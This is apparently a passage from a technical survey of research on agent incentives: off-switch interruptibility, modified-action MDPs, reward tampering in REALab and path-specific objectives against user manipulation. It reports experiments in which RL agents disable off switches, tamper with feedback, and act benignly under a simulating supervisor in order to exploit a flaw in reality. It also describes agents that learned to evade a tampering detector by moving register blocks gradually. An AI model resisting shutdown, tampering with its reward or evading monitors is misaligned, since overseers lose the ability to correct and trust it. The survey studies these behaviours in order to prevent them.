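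The guarantees require an off switch that sometimes fails. An agent that is always stopped at the same place never learns what lies beyond it, so θ_t, the probability that the switch works, has to stay below 1 during training. For Q-learning, one schedule that works is θ_t = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the switch fails one time in ten after 100 visits and one time in a hundred after 10,000. For the universal agent, θ_t is 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so the switch still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. That failure rate may be tolerable in a simulator, but not for a robot working near people.

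Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, instead proposed moving the agent into a simulation when the operator presses the button. The agent still appears to collect reward there, so it has no lost reward to learn from. This requires a simulation good enough to stand in for the real task.

### Off switches and whisky in *AI Safety Gridworlds*

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues tested the predictions with neural networks. In their off-switch environment, the agent walks down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On one tile, it has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place until the episode ends after 100 steps, for a total of −100. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. An agent that never presses the button averages less than −25 per episode, so it would score higher on average by taking the detour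 to press it.

Leike and colleagues trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow. A2C is on-policy, which means it learns the value of the policy it is following. Rainbow, a form of deep Q-learning, is off-policy, so it can learn about one policy while following another. Each agent had a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for a million steps. They repeated the training with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable.

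A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theorem predicts. Using the button changed the plotted results by only 4 points. Rainbow's indifference also depended on which move it learned from. When an interruption replaced the agent's chosen move, "left", with "up", Rainbow had to learn from "up", and Leike and colleagues had to modify their implementation to make it do so.

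In their whisky-and-gold environment, reaching the gold gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. A flask of whisky on the direct route gives a reward of 5, but after drinking it the agent takes random actions 90% of the time and needs much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky, but it learned to walk around the flask when the researchers replaced its Q-learning update with a Sarsa update. They did not run A2C here because the whisky changes the rate of random exploratory actions, and A2C doesn't explore by taking random actions at a set rate.

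Leike and colleagues attributed both results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. An off-policy algorithm learns the policy that would be best "if it could be followed", so it values the state after the whisky as though it could still walk straight to the gold, whereas an on-policy algorithm learns how it will actually perform there.

### A diagram of what the algorithm optimises

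When a supervisor overrides an agent, or whisky makes its moves random, the agent chooses one action and carries out another. Langlois and Everitt (2021) built a general model of this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Their modified-action Markov decision process has the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards, plus a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. The model covers supervisors, safety constraints, faulty motors and errors from compressing a policy to fit small hardware. Because P_A can depend on the whole of π, it also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's network before letting it act.

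An agent could respond to such modifications in two ways. It could change the state of the world, for example by disabling an off switch or hiding from its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call an algorithm's tendency to favour such policies an adversarial state incentive. The agent could also shape its policy so that the supervisor lets more of its actions through, for example by looking harmless under inspection. They call the tendency to favour these policies an adversarial policy incentive.

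Both are kinds of response incentive on P_A. In the diagram, the decision node is the policy Π, which has an arrow from P_A because the modifications affect what the algorithm learns. A response incentive requires two directed paths from P_A to the same reward, one through Π and one that avoids it. The place where the paths meet determines the kind of incentive:

- P_A → Π → A0 → R0 and P_A → A0 → R0 meet at the action A0, before the path through Π has reached a later state. This allows an adversarial policy incentive.
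- P_A → Π → A0 → S1 → R1 and P_A → A1 → R1 meet at R1, after the path through Π has passed through the state S1. This allows an adversarial state incentive.

A diagram of the real environment contains all these arrows and therefore allows both incentives for every algorithm, so it can't explain why Rainbow left the button alone. Langlois and Everitt instead drew the problem that an algorithm's equations solve, which may differ from the problem in the environment where it runs. In Q-learning's diagram, the policy alone determines the actions, so the arrows from P_A to A0 and A1 disappear. The only remaining paths from P_A to a reward go through Π, so neither incentive is possible. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the diagrams as a way to analyse the causal assumptions that algorithms make about their environment.

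They applied this to four objectives, which all give the same optimal policies when nothing modifies the agent's actions:

| Objective | Algorithm | How it values the next state | Adversarial state incentive | Adversarial policy incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Does not value states; compares total rewards of whole policies | Possible | Possible |
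| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | By the best available action | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | By an action sampled from the agent's policy | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | By the action the agent actually carries out | Possible | Ruled out |

The proof for Bellman optimality is very short. P_A does not appear in the equation Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)], so the solution gives the optimal policy for the same world without modifications, even though the agent trains with them.

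To see how the objectives differ, suppose an agent can take a short route or a detour. At the end of the short route, it gets a reward of 10 for walking on and 0 for standing still. It always chooses to walk on, but half the time a supervisor makes it stand still. The detour passes a button that disables the supervisor's control, and always gives a reward of 8. There is no discounting.

The Q-learning and Sarsa agents record each outcome under the action they carried out. "Walk on" therefore keeps a value of 10 and "stand still" a value of 0, however often the supervisor steps in. The algorithms then value the short route as follows:

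- Q-learning uses the better action, so it compares 10 with 8 and takes the short route.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the action its own policy would choose, which is to walk on. It also compares 10 with 8.
- Empirical Sarsa averages over what really happens, so it compares 5 with 8 and takes the detour to the button.
- An evolution strategy tries out whole policies and finds that one earns 5 and the other 8. It also takes the detour.

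The Q-learning agent earns 5 on average instead of the 8 it could have earned, and more training doesn't help. But if a programmer records the action the agent chose instead of the action it carried out, half of the "walk on" outcomes are 0. The value of walking on then falls to 5, and Q-learning also goes to the button. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code for this reason.

Empirical Sarsa considers modifications at later steps but ignores them for the action it is choosing now, which can leave it without a stable policy. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, a modification occurs only if the agent chooses a certain action with probability 1. As long as the agent sometimes chooses something else, that action looks best, so the agent should always choose it. Once it does, the modification begins and the action no longer looks best. They proved that when a solution exists,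 the algorithm converges to it. They also proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge, in each case assuming that the agent carries out every action in every state infinitely often.

### A supervisor with a simulator

Langlois and Everitt then tested these predictions directly by running the four algorithms. For reward maximisation they used UH-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy designed for noisy rewards.

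They built their own environment, Simulation-Oversight, to separate the two incentives. The agent first chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In the simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3, respectively. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, which earns −3.

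The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and all 100 runs of an algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment:

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
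| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| UH-CMA-ES | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task properly would average 1.8. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with that policy because of how the code broke ties, but they learned a worse one during training.

Each algorithm behaved as its diagram predicts. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa acted as if there were no supervisor. Empirical Sarsa avoided the state where the supervisor intervenes, but did nothing to look better under inspection. The evolution strategy behaved well in the simulation in order to exploit the flaw in reality, though it needed orders of magnitude more training data to learn to do this. Langlois and Everitt call its policy a kind of "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that cooperates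 only until it can safely stop. They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low reward, because they try to exploit the flaw openly, which reveals it to the supervisor.

This is good evidence for the analysis, because all four agents faced the same environment and could have gained by adapting to the supervisor, yet the two whose diagrams lack the paths did not adapt. However, the predictions came mostly from the equations. Orseau and Armstrong had already predicted how Q-learning and Sarsa would behave around interruptions without using diagrams. The diagrams added the distinction between the two adversarial incentives, which separates Empirical Sarsa from the evolution strategy.

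### The off switch and the whisky again

Langlois and Everitt also ran the four algorithms in modified versions of the two environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They added a cell to the off-switch grid so that interruptions would depend only on the agent's current state. They shrank the whisky grid from 6 by 3 cells to 4 by 2. Random moves do less harm on a small grid, so they made the drunk agent's random moves tend away from the gold.

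The final policies matched the predictions. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and UH-CMA-ES disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The main text reports 15 runs of 100 million steps for these environments, but an appendix describes 10 runs of 10 million steps. The commands in the published code, Langlois's *MAMDP Experiments*, also use 10 runs.

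The one exception was in the off-switch environment, where Virtual Sarsa's average probability of disabling the switch rose late in training and individual runs moved back and forth between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the learning rate. The convergence theorem requires a rate that shrinks over time, but with such a rate the agents learned extremely slowly how bad a permanent interruption is, so the researchers fixed it at 0.1. They also kept exploration at 10%, although the theorem for Virtual Sarsa requires the policy to become fully greedy. Their explanation is plausible because the experiment didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but they tried no other learning rate, so they didn't show that changing it would stop the fluctuation.

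In a smaller experiment, the agent chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and P_A favoured whichever actions its policy made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the action worth 1 and averaged −0.46. UH-CMA-ES gave most of its probability to the action worth −1 and averaged 0.55. The researchers also tested REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. It split its choices almost equally between the actions worth 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54, which is worse than ignoring the modification. None of the four objectives explains this result, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

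### Why the on-policy explanation failed

Langlois and Everitt conclude that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy is "not predictive" of how it responds to interruption, and that its response depends on the objective it satisfies in the limit. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, but it behaved like Q-learning, which is off-policy, and did not disable the off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy are both on-policy, but they behaved differently from each other under the simulating supervisor.

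The old explanation is partly right if "on-policy" means learning the value of what the agent actually does. Virtual Sarsa is then off-policy whenever someone overrides it, because it learns the value of a policy that the override prevents it from following. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa uses the same kind of update, and Leike and colleagues knew that a simple modification could make some on-policy algorithms safely interruptible. But this narrower definition still doesn't distinguish Empirical Sarsa from the evolution strategy.

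### Ignoring damage

None of the four algorithms behaved correctly in both gridworlds. An agent that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores the whisky, because overrides and whisky change its actions in the same formal way. A robot trained by Q-learning might similarly take a shortcut that wrecks its motors, because it values the states after the damage as if the motors still worked.

Designers can sometimes get around this by choosing which action to record. If they record the action carried out when a supervisor intervenes, Q-learning ignores the supervisor. If the agent is drunk or damaged and they record the action it chose, the random movements count as part of how the world works, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. Designers have to know which kind of modification is happening each time. The method also works only if the modification depends on what the policy does in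 the current state, so it can't be used for the simulating supervisor, who stops an agent in reality because of what it would do in the simulation.

Indifference is also the wrong response to an interruption that the agent should prepare for. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that its operators switch off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. The robot should leave its tasks in a safe condition beforehand, and they suggest that this may need a completely different solution. An indifferent agent also does not protect its off switch. It will disable the switch if the button lies on its shortest route, much like a change-ignoring agent near the tiles that hold its reward function.

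### Beyond small tables

The convergence theorems apply to agents that store a separate value for each pair of state and action and try every pair infinitely often. Interruptions can prevent an agent from trying every pair, even when it explores at random. If a supervisor blocks an action every time, the agent never discovers that action's value, and the theorems do not guarantee what the agent will learn.

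The evidence from neural networks is limited and comes mainly from Rainbow in two gridworlds. Leike and colleagues had turned off one of Rainbow's standard features, multi-step returns. With this feature, the agent learns from the rewards of several consecutive steps it actually took, so the effects of interruptions enter its estimates. When Leike and colleagues used three-step returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky. By the same reasoning, it might learn to press the button that disables the off switch. An engineer could therefore lose the safety property by turning on a common performance improvement.

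Interruption raises a further problem for agents with memory. A recurrent network carries a summary of the past from step to step, and after an interruption that summary may no longer fit the agent's situation. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) sets out experiments on this with simulated drones that an operator sometimes steers by hand. The design uses transplants of the network's internal state to separate the effect of degraded memory from the effect of the drone's changed position.

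The largest gap concerns policy-gradient methods. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether these methods could easily be made safely interruptible. An agent trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, pressed the button, and REINFORCE, another such method, fitted none of the four objectives. Developers also use policy-gradient methods to train language models, so the results for Q-learning give little reason to expect those models to be indifferent to shutdown.

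Current safety guidance relies on mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with, rather than on such indifference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point through such mechanisms, and advises developers to build them outside the agent's reasoning loop. In the off-switch gridworld, this would mean putting the button where the agent can't step on it.

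## Reward tampering tested in deep reinforcement learning, 2020

Before 2020, most evidence on reward tampering came from proofs about optimal agents and experiments in small gridworlds. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained neural network agents in a 3D world where they could tamper with their feedback. To their knowledge, they were the first to study tampering incentives in deep reinforcement learning.

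The motivating example is a personal assistant trained to maximise its user's satisfaction ratings. The assistant could learn to change the user's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. The designers want it to serve the user's current preferences, even though it can influence every channel through which the user expresses them.

### Feedback as a physical object

In most reinforcement learning experiments, the reward reaches the learning algorithm through code that the agent can't change. In *REALab* (2020), Kumar, Uesato and colleagues describe a simulated 3D world where feedback instead passes through "registers", objects that the agent can push, carry or throw.

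Each register in the experiments represents a number as the distance between a base block and an offset block. Moving the offset block corrupts the next reading, while moving the base block corrupts all later readings, much as moving the zero mark on a ruler would.

Kumar and colleagues formalise the problem as a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. This builds on the corrupt reward decision process of 2017, but lets the agent ask for kinds of feedback other than rewards. At each step t:

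- The agent is in state S_t, takes an action A_t and submits a query K_t.
- The user answers with the true feedback, δ(S_t, K_t).
- The world moves to state S_{t+1}, and the agent sees c(S_{t+1}, K_t, δ(S_t, K_t)), where c is the corruption function.

The corruption depends on the new state, so the agent's latest action can affect it. The researchers score the agent by the true reward.

### Asking about one action while taking another

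Uesato and colleagues use approval as feedback. Each query names a possible action, and the supervisor rates that action, taking its long-term consequences into account. Because the rating already accounts for those consequences, the agent maximises only its next rating. This is called myopic optimisation and is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.

A myopic agent gains nothing by crossing a room to reach a register it could tamper with later, but it can still gain from an action that tampers immediately. In ordinary approval training, the agent receives a rating for the action it takes, so tampering corrupts its own rating and the agent never sees the true one.

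A person could prevent this by rating each proposed action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would have to wait for a reply at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. The policy-gradient version works as follows:

1. Observe the state s.
2. Draw two actions independently from the current policy π_θ: an action a to carry out and an action k to ask about.
3. Carry out a, which leads to the state s′.
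4. Receive the rating of k, which may be corrupt: d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).
5. Update the policy's parameters: θ ← θ + α · d̃ · ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s).

Here α is the learning rate, and ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s) is the change in the parameters that makes k more likely. A high rating for k therefore makes the agent more likely to choose k in future. If k always equals a, this becomes ordinary approval training.

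### Why the corruption cancels out

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every query, so that c(s′, k, d) = d + c_{s′}. Some restriction is necessary, because no algorithm could learn from a register that always showed the same number.

Under this assumption, the average update (leaving out α) is

E[(δ(s, k) + c_{s′}) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_{s′}] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

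The corruption c_{s′} depends on the action a, while ∇ log π(k | s) depends on the query k. The agent draws a and k independently, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages. The last factor is zero:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ_k π(k | s) · ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σ_k π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so raising every rating by the same amount has no average effect on the policy. Corruption makes individual updates noisier, but the average update is the same as with uncorrupted ratings. In ordinary approval training, the corruption and the gradient depend on the same action, so the average of their product can't be split into separate averages, and the corruption term remains.

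Suppose the agent has two actions, "work" and "tamper". The supervisor's true rating is 1 for work and 0 for tamper, but tampering adds 10 to the rating the agent sees at that step. In ordinary approval training, the agent sees 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper.

With decoupling, suppose the agent tampers with probability p. The extra 10 then appears with probability p whichever action the agent asks about, so the average ratings are:

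- Work: 1 + 10p
- Tamper: 10p

With decoupling, work is always rated 1 higher than tampering. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of tampering, and p is the probability of tampering, the average update is p(1 − p) × (rating of tampering − rating of work). This equals −p(1 − p) with decoupling and 9p(1 − p) without it, so for any p between 0 and 1, decoupled training makes tampering less likely and ordinary training makes it more likely.

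Uesato and colleagues ran this example 100 times with random starting preferences. Agents trained with decoupled policy gradients favoured work on more than 80% of steps in 95 runs, while agents trained with ordinary approval never did. They attribute the five decoupled failures to starting preferences so unfavourable that the agent hardly explored.

They also generated 1,000 random decision processes, each with ten states and four actions, in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. They counted an agent as successful if it earned more than 80% as much true reward as the agent that supplied the ratings. The decoupled agent succeeded in all 1,000 processes, and the ordinary approval agent succeeded in 35%.

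### Tampering that raises only its own rating

The result changes if tampering adds 10 only to ratings of "tamper". The average rating is then 1 for "work" and still 10p for "tamper", so "tamper" has the higher average once p exceeds 0.1. An agent that starts by tampering 5% of the time learns to stop, while one that starts at 20% learns to tamper more and more. Ordinary approval training compares 10 with 1, so it favours tampering at any starting rate.

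Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing". They suspect that decoupling still gives some protection as long as the agent rarely takes these actions, but they leave a proof to future work.

This case matters for the personal assistant because a user it has persuaded to enjoy flattery will probably give higher ratings to flattery but not to accurate answers. Corruption of people's preferences may often take this form, and the theorem doesn't cover it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

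### The correction that Q-learning needs

Uesato and colleagues also built a decoupled version of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's rating. Drawing the action and the query independently was not enough.

The problem comes from changes in the policy during training. Suppose that, for 100 steps, the agent prefers to tamper, so 90% of its actions and 90% of its queries are "tamper". For the next 100 steps it prefers to work, and the proportions reverse. With the original corruption, which adds 10 to every rating, the average ratings are:

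| | Rating of work | Rating of tamper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 steps (tampers 90% of the time) | 10, from 10 queries | 9, from 90 queries |
| Next 100 steps (tampers 10% of the time) | 2, from 90 queries | 1, from 10 queries |
| All 200 steps | 2.8 | 8.2 |

Work has the higher rating in each period, but tamper has the higher rating overall, because the agent asks about tampering mostly when it is also tampering. This is confounding, since the changing policy causes both the query and the corruption.

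An importance-sampling correction fixes this problem by dividing the learning rate by the probability of the query. In the example, a query that the agent makes 10% of the time then counts nine times as much as one it makes 90% of the time. The overall averages become 6 for work and 5 for tamper, so work is again ahead by 1. Uesato and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the differences between the learned values converge to the differences between the true ratings.

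In the two-action example, the corrected algorithm favoured work on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs. Without the correction, it did so in 15 runs, depending on its starting values, and ordinary approval Q-learning did so in none.

### Apples and registers

The main experiment used a REALab task called Unlock Door. A large room contains small apples worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door, which the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first.

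Uesato and colleagues compared several kinds of agent:

- The standard agent learns from rewards that it reads from a register. It uses R2D2, a form of deep Q-learning for networks with memory.
- The non-embedded agent is the same, except that it receives the true rewards directly.
- The approval agents learn myopically from ratings of the actions they take. One uses Q-learning and another uses PPO, a policy-gradient method.
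- The decoupled approval agents differ from the approval agents by drawing the query separately.
- The tampering-detector agent is a standard agent with a penalty. A second network estimates the probability that the agent is tampering, and the episode ends if the estimate exceeds 0.5.

The ratings came from a simulated supervisor, the network of the trained non-embedded agent, which estimates how much reward will follow each action. This supervisor did not check for tampering or penalise it.

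The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. They trained most agents for eight hours, or about 100 million steps, and the standard agents for 24 hours.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Non-embedded | 6% | 14.8 |
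| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The non-embedded agent had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6% tampering rate is a rough measure of how often an agent disturbs the registers by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched this rate, while the ordinary version tampered three times as often. Decoupling also cut tampering by more than half with Q-learning, but the rate was still twice the baseline. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the importance-sampling correction may work less well with neural networks than with tables.

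The ordinary approval agents behaved as expected of myopic optimisers. They collected apples and did not seek out registers to tamper with, but when they came across one, they threw it to get a high reading and then returned to the apples.

Each result is the average of two training runs with different random seeds, measured over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard agents, whose rates varied by 20 points across three runs. The difference between 18% and 6% is therefore unlikely to be noise, though with two runs, an occasional bad run remains possible.

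### An agent that learned to avoid detection

Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector detected every episode of tampering by a previously unseen standard agent, but agents trained with the penalty eventually learned to evade it. They spun between the two blocks of a register, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode in 46% of episodes.

The same detector reduced tampering from 6% to 2% in the non-embedded agent, which had no reason to evade it. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining detection with a training method that doesn't reward undetected tampering. They also warn that designers may see tampering disappear during training and conclude that the penalty has worked, when the agent has learned to avoid detection.

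### When decoupling made no difference

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, agents collected good objects and avoided bad ones. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, while all the approval agents, decoupled or not, tampered in 1% to 3%.

Here, the researchers trained the simulated supervisor to avoid tampering by giving it access to both the true and observed rewards. Its ratings alone may have kept the agents away from the registers. A supervisor without this training often tampered when it performed the task itself, and so did agents that learned from its ratings. Decoupling protects the ratings from corruption, but the agent still learns any bad behavior that the supervisor approves of.

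The researchers also trained agents to imitate demonstrations. With direct access to the demonstrations, these agents tampered in 8% of episodes and averaged a reward of 14.0. When the demonstrations passed through registers, one imitation method earned about half as much reward and another about a quarter as much.

The registers encoded each demonstrated action as a whole number, so a displaced block could turn one action into another. The same displacement does little harm to approval training, because it shifts all the ratings together. The result therefore reflects how the researchers encoded the demonstrations more than it reflects imitation learning in general.

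### Incentives in the algorithm and in the diagram

These experiments directly test an incentive analysis, but the analysis doesn't use causal influence diagrams. Uesato and colleagues define incentives by what a learning algorithm does. An algorithm has "aligned convergence incentives" if its policy converges to one with the highest expected approval. It has "aligned update incentives" if, in every state, its average update does not lower expected approval.

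Neither definition mentions tampering. If the supervisor approves of tampering, an algorithm can satisfy both and still produce an agent that tampers.

A causal influence diagram of the ordinary approval agent has a path from its action through the register to the observed rating, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on the register. A diagram of the decoupled agent has separate nodes for the query and the action. The query affects the observed rating but not the register, so the graphical test rules out an incentive to control the register through the query. This agrees with the theorem and with the direction of the results.

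The two analyses give different results when tampering raises only the rating of tampering itself. The arrows stay the same, so the graph still rules out an incentive to tamper, but training makes tampering more common once p exceeds 0.1. The agent draws its queries and actions from the same policy, so any update that makes "tamper" a more likely query also makes it a more likely action, even though the query itself doesn't move the register. Q-learning without the correction fails in a similar way.

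Treating the whole policy as the decision doesn't solve the problem, because the graph then has a path from the policy through the action and the register to the rating, and so allows an incentive to tamper. In the original two-action example, the average observed rating is (1 − p)(1 + 10p) + p · 10p = 1 + 9p, which is highest when the agent always tampers. But decoupled policy gradients don't maximise this average, because their updates ignore the effect of the action on the rating. As with Q-learning and off switches, the analyst must work out which problem the algorithm solves before drawing the diagram.

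Uesato and colleagues make the same point about earlier work, which mostly assumed that the agent's utility function was known. Their Q-learning agents learn different policies with and without the correction, even though both receive the same feedback. The researchers regard the two kinds of analysis as complementary, since diagrams can suggest designs and a closer study of the algorithm can check the assumptions behind them.

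Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, later brought this work into the theory of causal influence diagrams. They treat the mechanism that produces the reward as a delicate state, a part of the world that the agent should not use as a means to reward. They point out that removing the incentive to tamper with it is safe only if the agent is unlikely to damage it by accident. In Unlock Door, even the agent with nothing to gain from disturbing the registers did so in 6% of episodes.

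### The supervisor in the experiments

The simulated supervisor had already learned the task from uncorrupted rewards and could rate any action at any moment. The agents could corrupt the ratings they received but could not change the supervisor's judgement. The experiment therefore tests whether decoupling protects the channel between supervisor and agent, but not whether it would protect a user whom the agent can persuade.

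The simulated supervisor also gave the approval agents an advantage over the standard agent, because their ratings came from a network that knew which actions lead to apples. The standard agent had to learn this. The fall from 78% to 26% therefore can't be attributed to myopic optimisation alone. The comparison between ordinary and decoupled approval is fairer because both agents had the same supervisor.

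At one rating per second, a human supervisor would need more than three years without a break to give 100 million ratings. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their agents need too much data, but they cite approval-based systems that learned an Atari game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Decoupling also makes the supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor must judge an action that the agent didn't take, without seeing what it would have led to.

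The theory doesn't fully cover the experiments either. The convergence proof for Q-learning applies to agents that store a separate value for each state and action, and the proof for policy gradients guarantees convergence to the best policy only in special cases. Uesato and colleagues also say that corruption in REALab doesn't always add the same amount to every rating. The low tampering rates are therefore some evidence that decoupling works outside the theorem's conditions.

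That evidence comes only from REALab, where agents corrupt their feedback by moving blocks. A deployed system might do so by editing a file or persuading a person, so passing the REALab test doesn't establish that an agent would leave other feedback mechanisms alone.

### Later uses

No independent group appears to have repeated the REALab experiments. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts of the two papers on LessWrong, they called REALab "our internal platform", so outsiders may not have had access to it. The two-action example is much easier to repeat, since the paper gives the example's rules and pseudo-code for the decoupled algorithms.

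Later researchers extended the argument more than the experiment. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) applied it to process-based feedback, in which people rate a system's individual steps instead of the final outcome. If a step changes the user's later preferences, the change doesn't affect that step's rating, so training doesn't reward the system for causing it. The paper describes decoupled approval as "a particularly pure version" of this approach. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also combined approval with myopic optimisation, but they found through causal analysis that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

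## Side effects and the manipulation of users, 2019 to 2026

An instrumental control incentive covers only what an agent uses as a means to reward. The definition deliberately excludes changes the agent makes as a by-product of pursuing something else. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues point out that every optimal policy might change a variable in the same way, yet there is no such incentive on the variable because it has no effect on utility. The 2021 paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues has the same gap and lists side effects among the questions for future work.

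### Changing a variable and using it

The main example in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* is a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects the results both directly and through attendance. We could extend the example with the campus café's revenue, which falls when students stay at home and has no effect on the test.

Under Carey and colleagues' definition, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if the decision can change the variable and that change affects utility. The lecturer's decision can change the café's takings, but that change doesn't affect the lecturer's utility. The lecturer therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the takings, even if the best decision for the test results puts the café out of business.

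The 2020 paper names only the combination of the two conditions and has no separate concept for an agent's impact on its surroundings. *Agent Incentives* does the same. It takes the first condition from older work on influence diagrams, where it is called "responsiveness", and describes the instrumental control incentive as a hybrid of responsiveness and value of control.

An analyst can use a diagram to look for pure side effects, which can occur only in variables that are downstream of the decision and have no directed path to a utility node. This method misses any variable left out of the diagram. It also doesn't cover a variable such as a user's opinion, which an agent might change on purpose in one situation and by accident in another.

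### Delicate states

In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers find it hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. They give five reasons why a state might be subtle:

- People may have no agreed ranking of its values, or it may be unethical to write one down. Political views are an example.
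- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not be able to describe it reliably.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. If the state is the reward function itself, an altered version may no longer penalise the agent for altering it.
- The law may forbid the reward. Rewarding a trading system for moving a market price could amount to market manipulation.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate, much as a judge applies the law without weighing the political consequences.

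Even if the reward leaves out a delicate state such as users' opinions, a system rewarded for clicks can still gain by changing those opinions, because they affect clicks.

Farquhar and colleagues propose removing that gain, which makes the system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. They also give an example from computer security, where making users type the name of a file collection before deleting it prevents accidents but does not stop an intruder. Their method similarly suits situations where accidental damage is unlikely but deliberate interference is easy.

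### Cutting the path through the delicate state

The method comes from research on separating the causal paths by which one variable affects another, which fairness researchers had already used. Carey and colleagues describe a system that predicts car accidents from a driver's address, which depends partly on race in their hypothetical population. Some people would accept race influencing the prediction if it does so only through the address, and path-specific definitions of fairness allow such exceptions.

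A path-specific objective applies this idea to an agent's reward. It counts the effect of an action on reward except for the part that passes through the delicate state. In the notation of Farquhar and colleagues, S is the robust part of the state, which the agent may use freely, and Z is the delicate part. To score an action a, the designers:

1. choose a default action ā and a policy π for the agent's later actions;
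2. estimate Z_ā, the values the delicate state would take if the agent chose ā;
3. simulate what happens if the agent chooses a and then follows π, with the delicate state held at Z_ā;
4. add up the rewards in that simulation.

The formal definition also subtracts the total reward under the default action. That total is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

Suppose a video site shows a viewer one video today and one tomorrow, and earns 1 for each click. She clicks on a news video with probability 0.6. She clicks on a conspiracy video with probability 0.5, which rises to 0.8 once the site has shown her one. News doesn't change her interests, and the designers make it the default. Tomorrow the site will show whichever video she is more likely to click on.

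| Today's video | Expected clicks | Path-specific score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Conspiracy | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |

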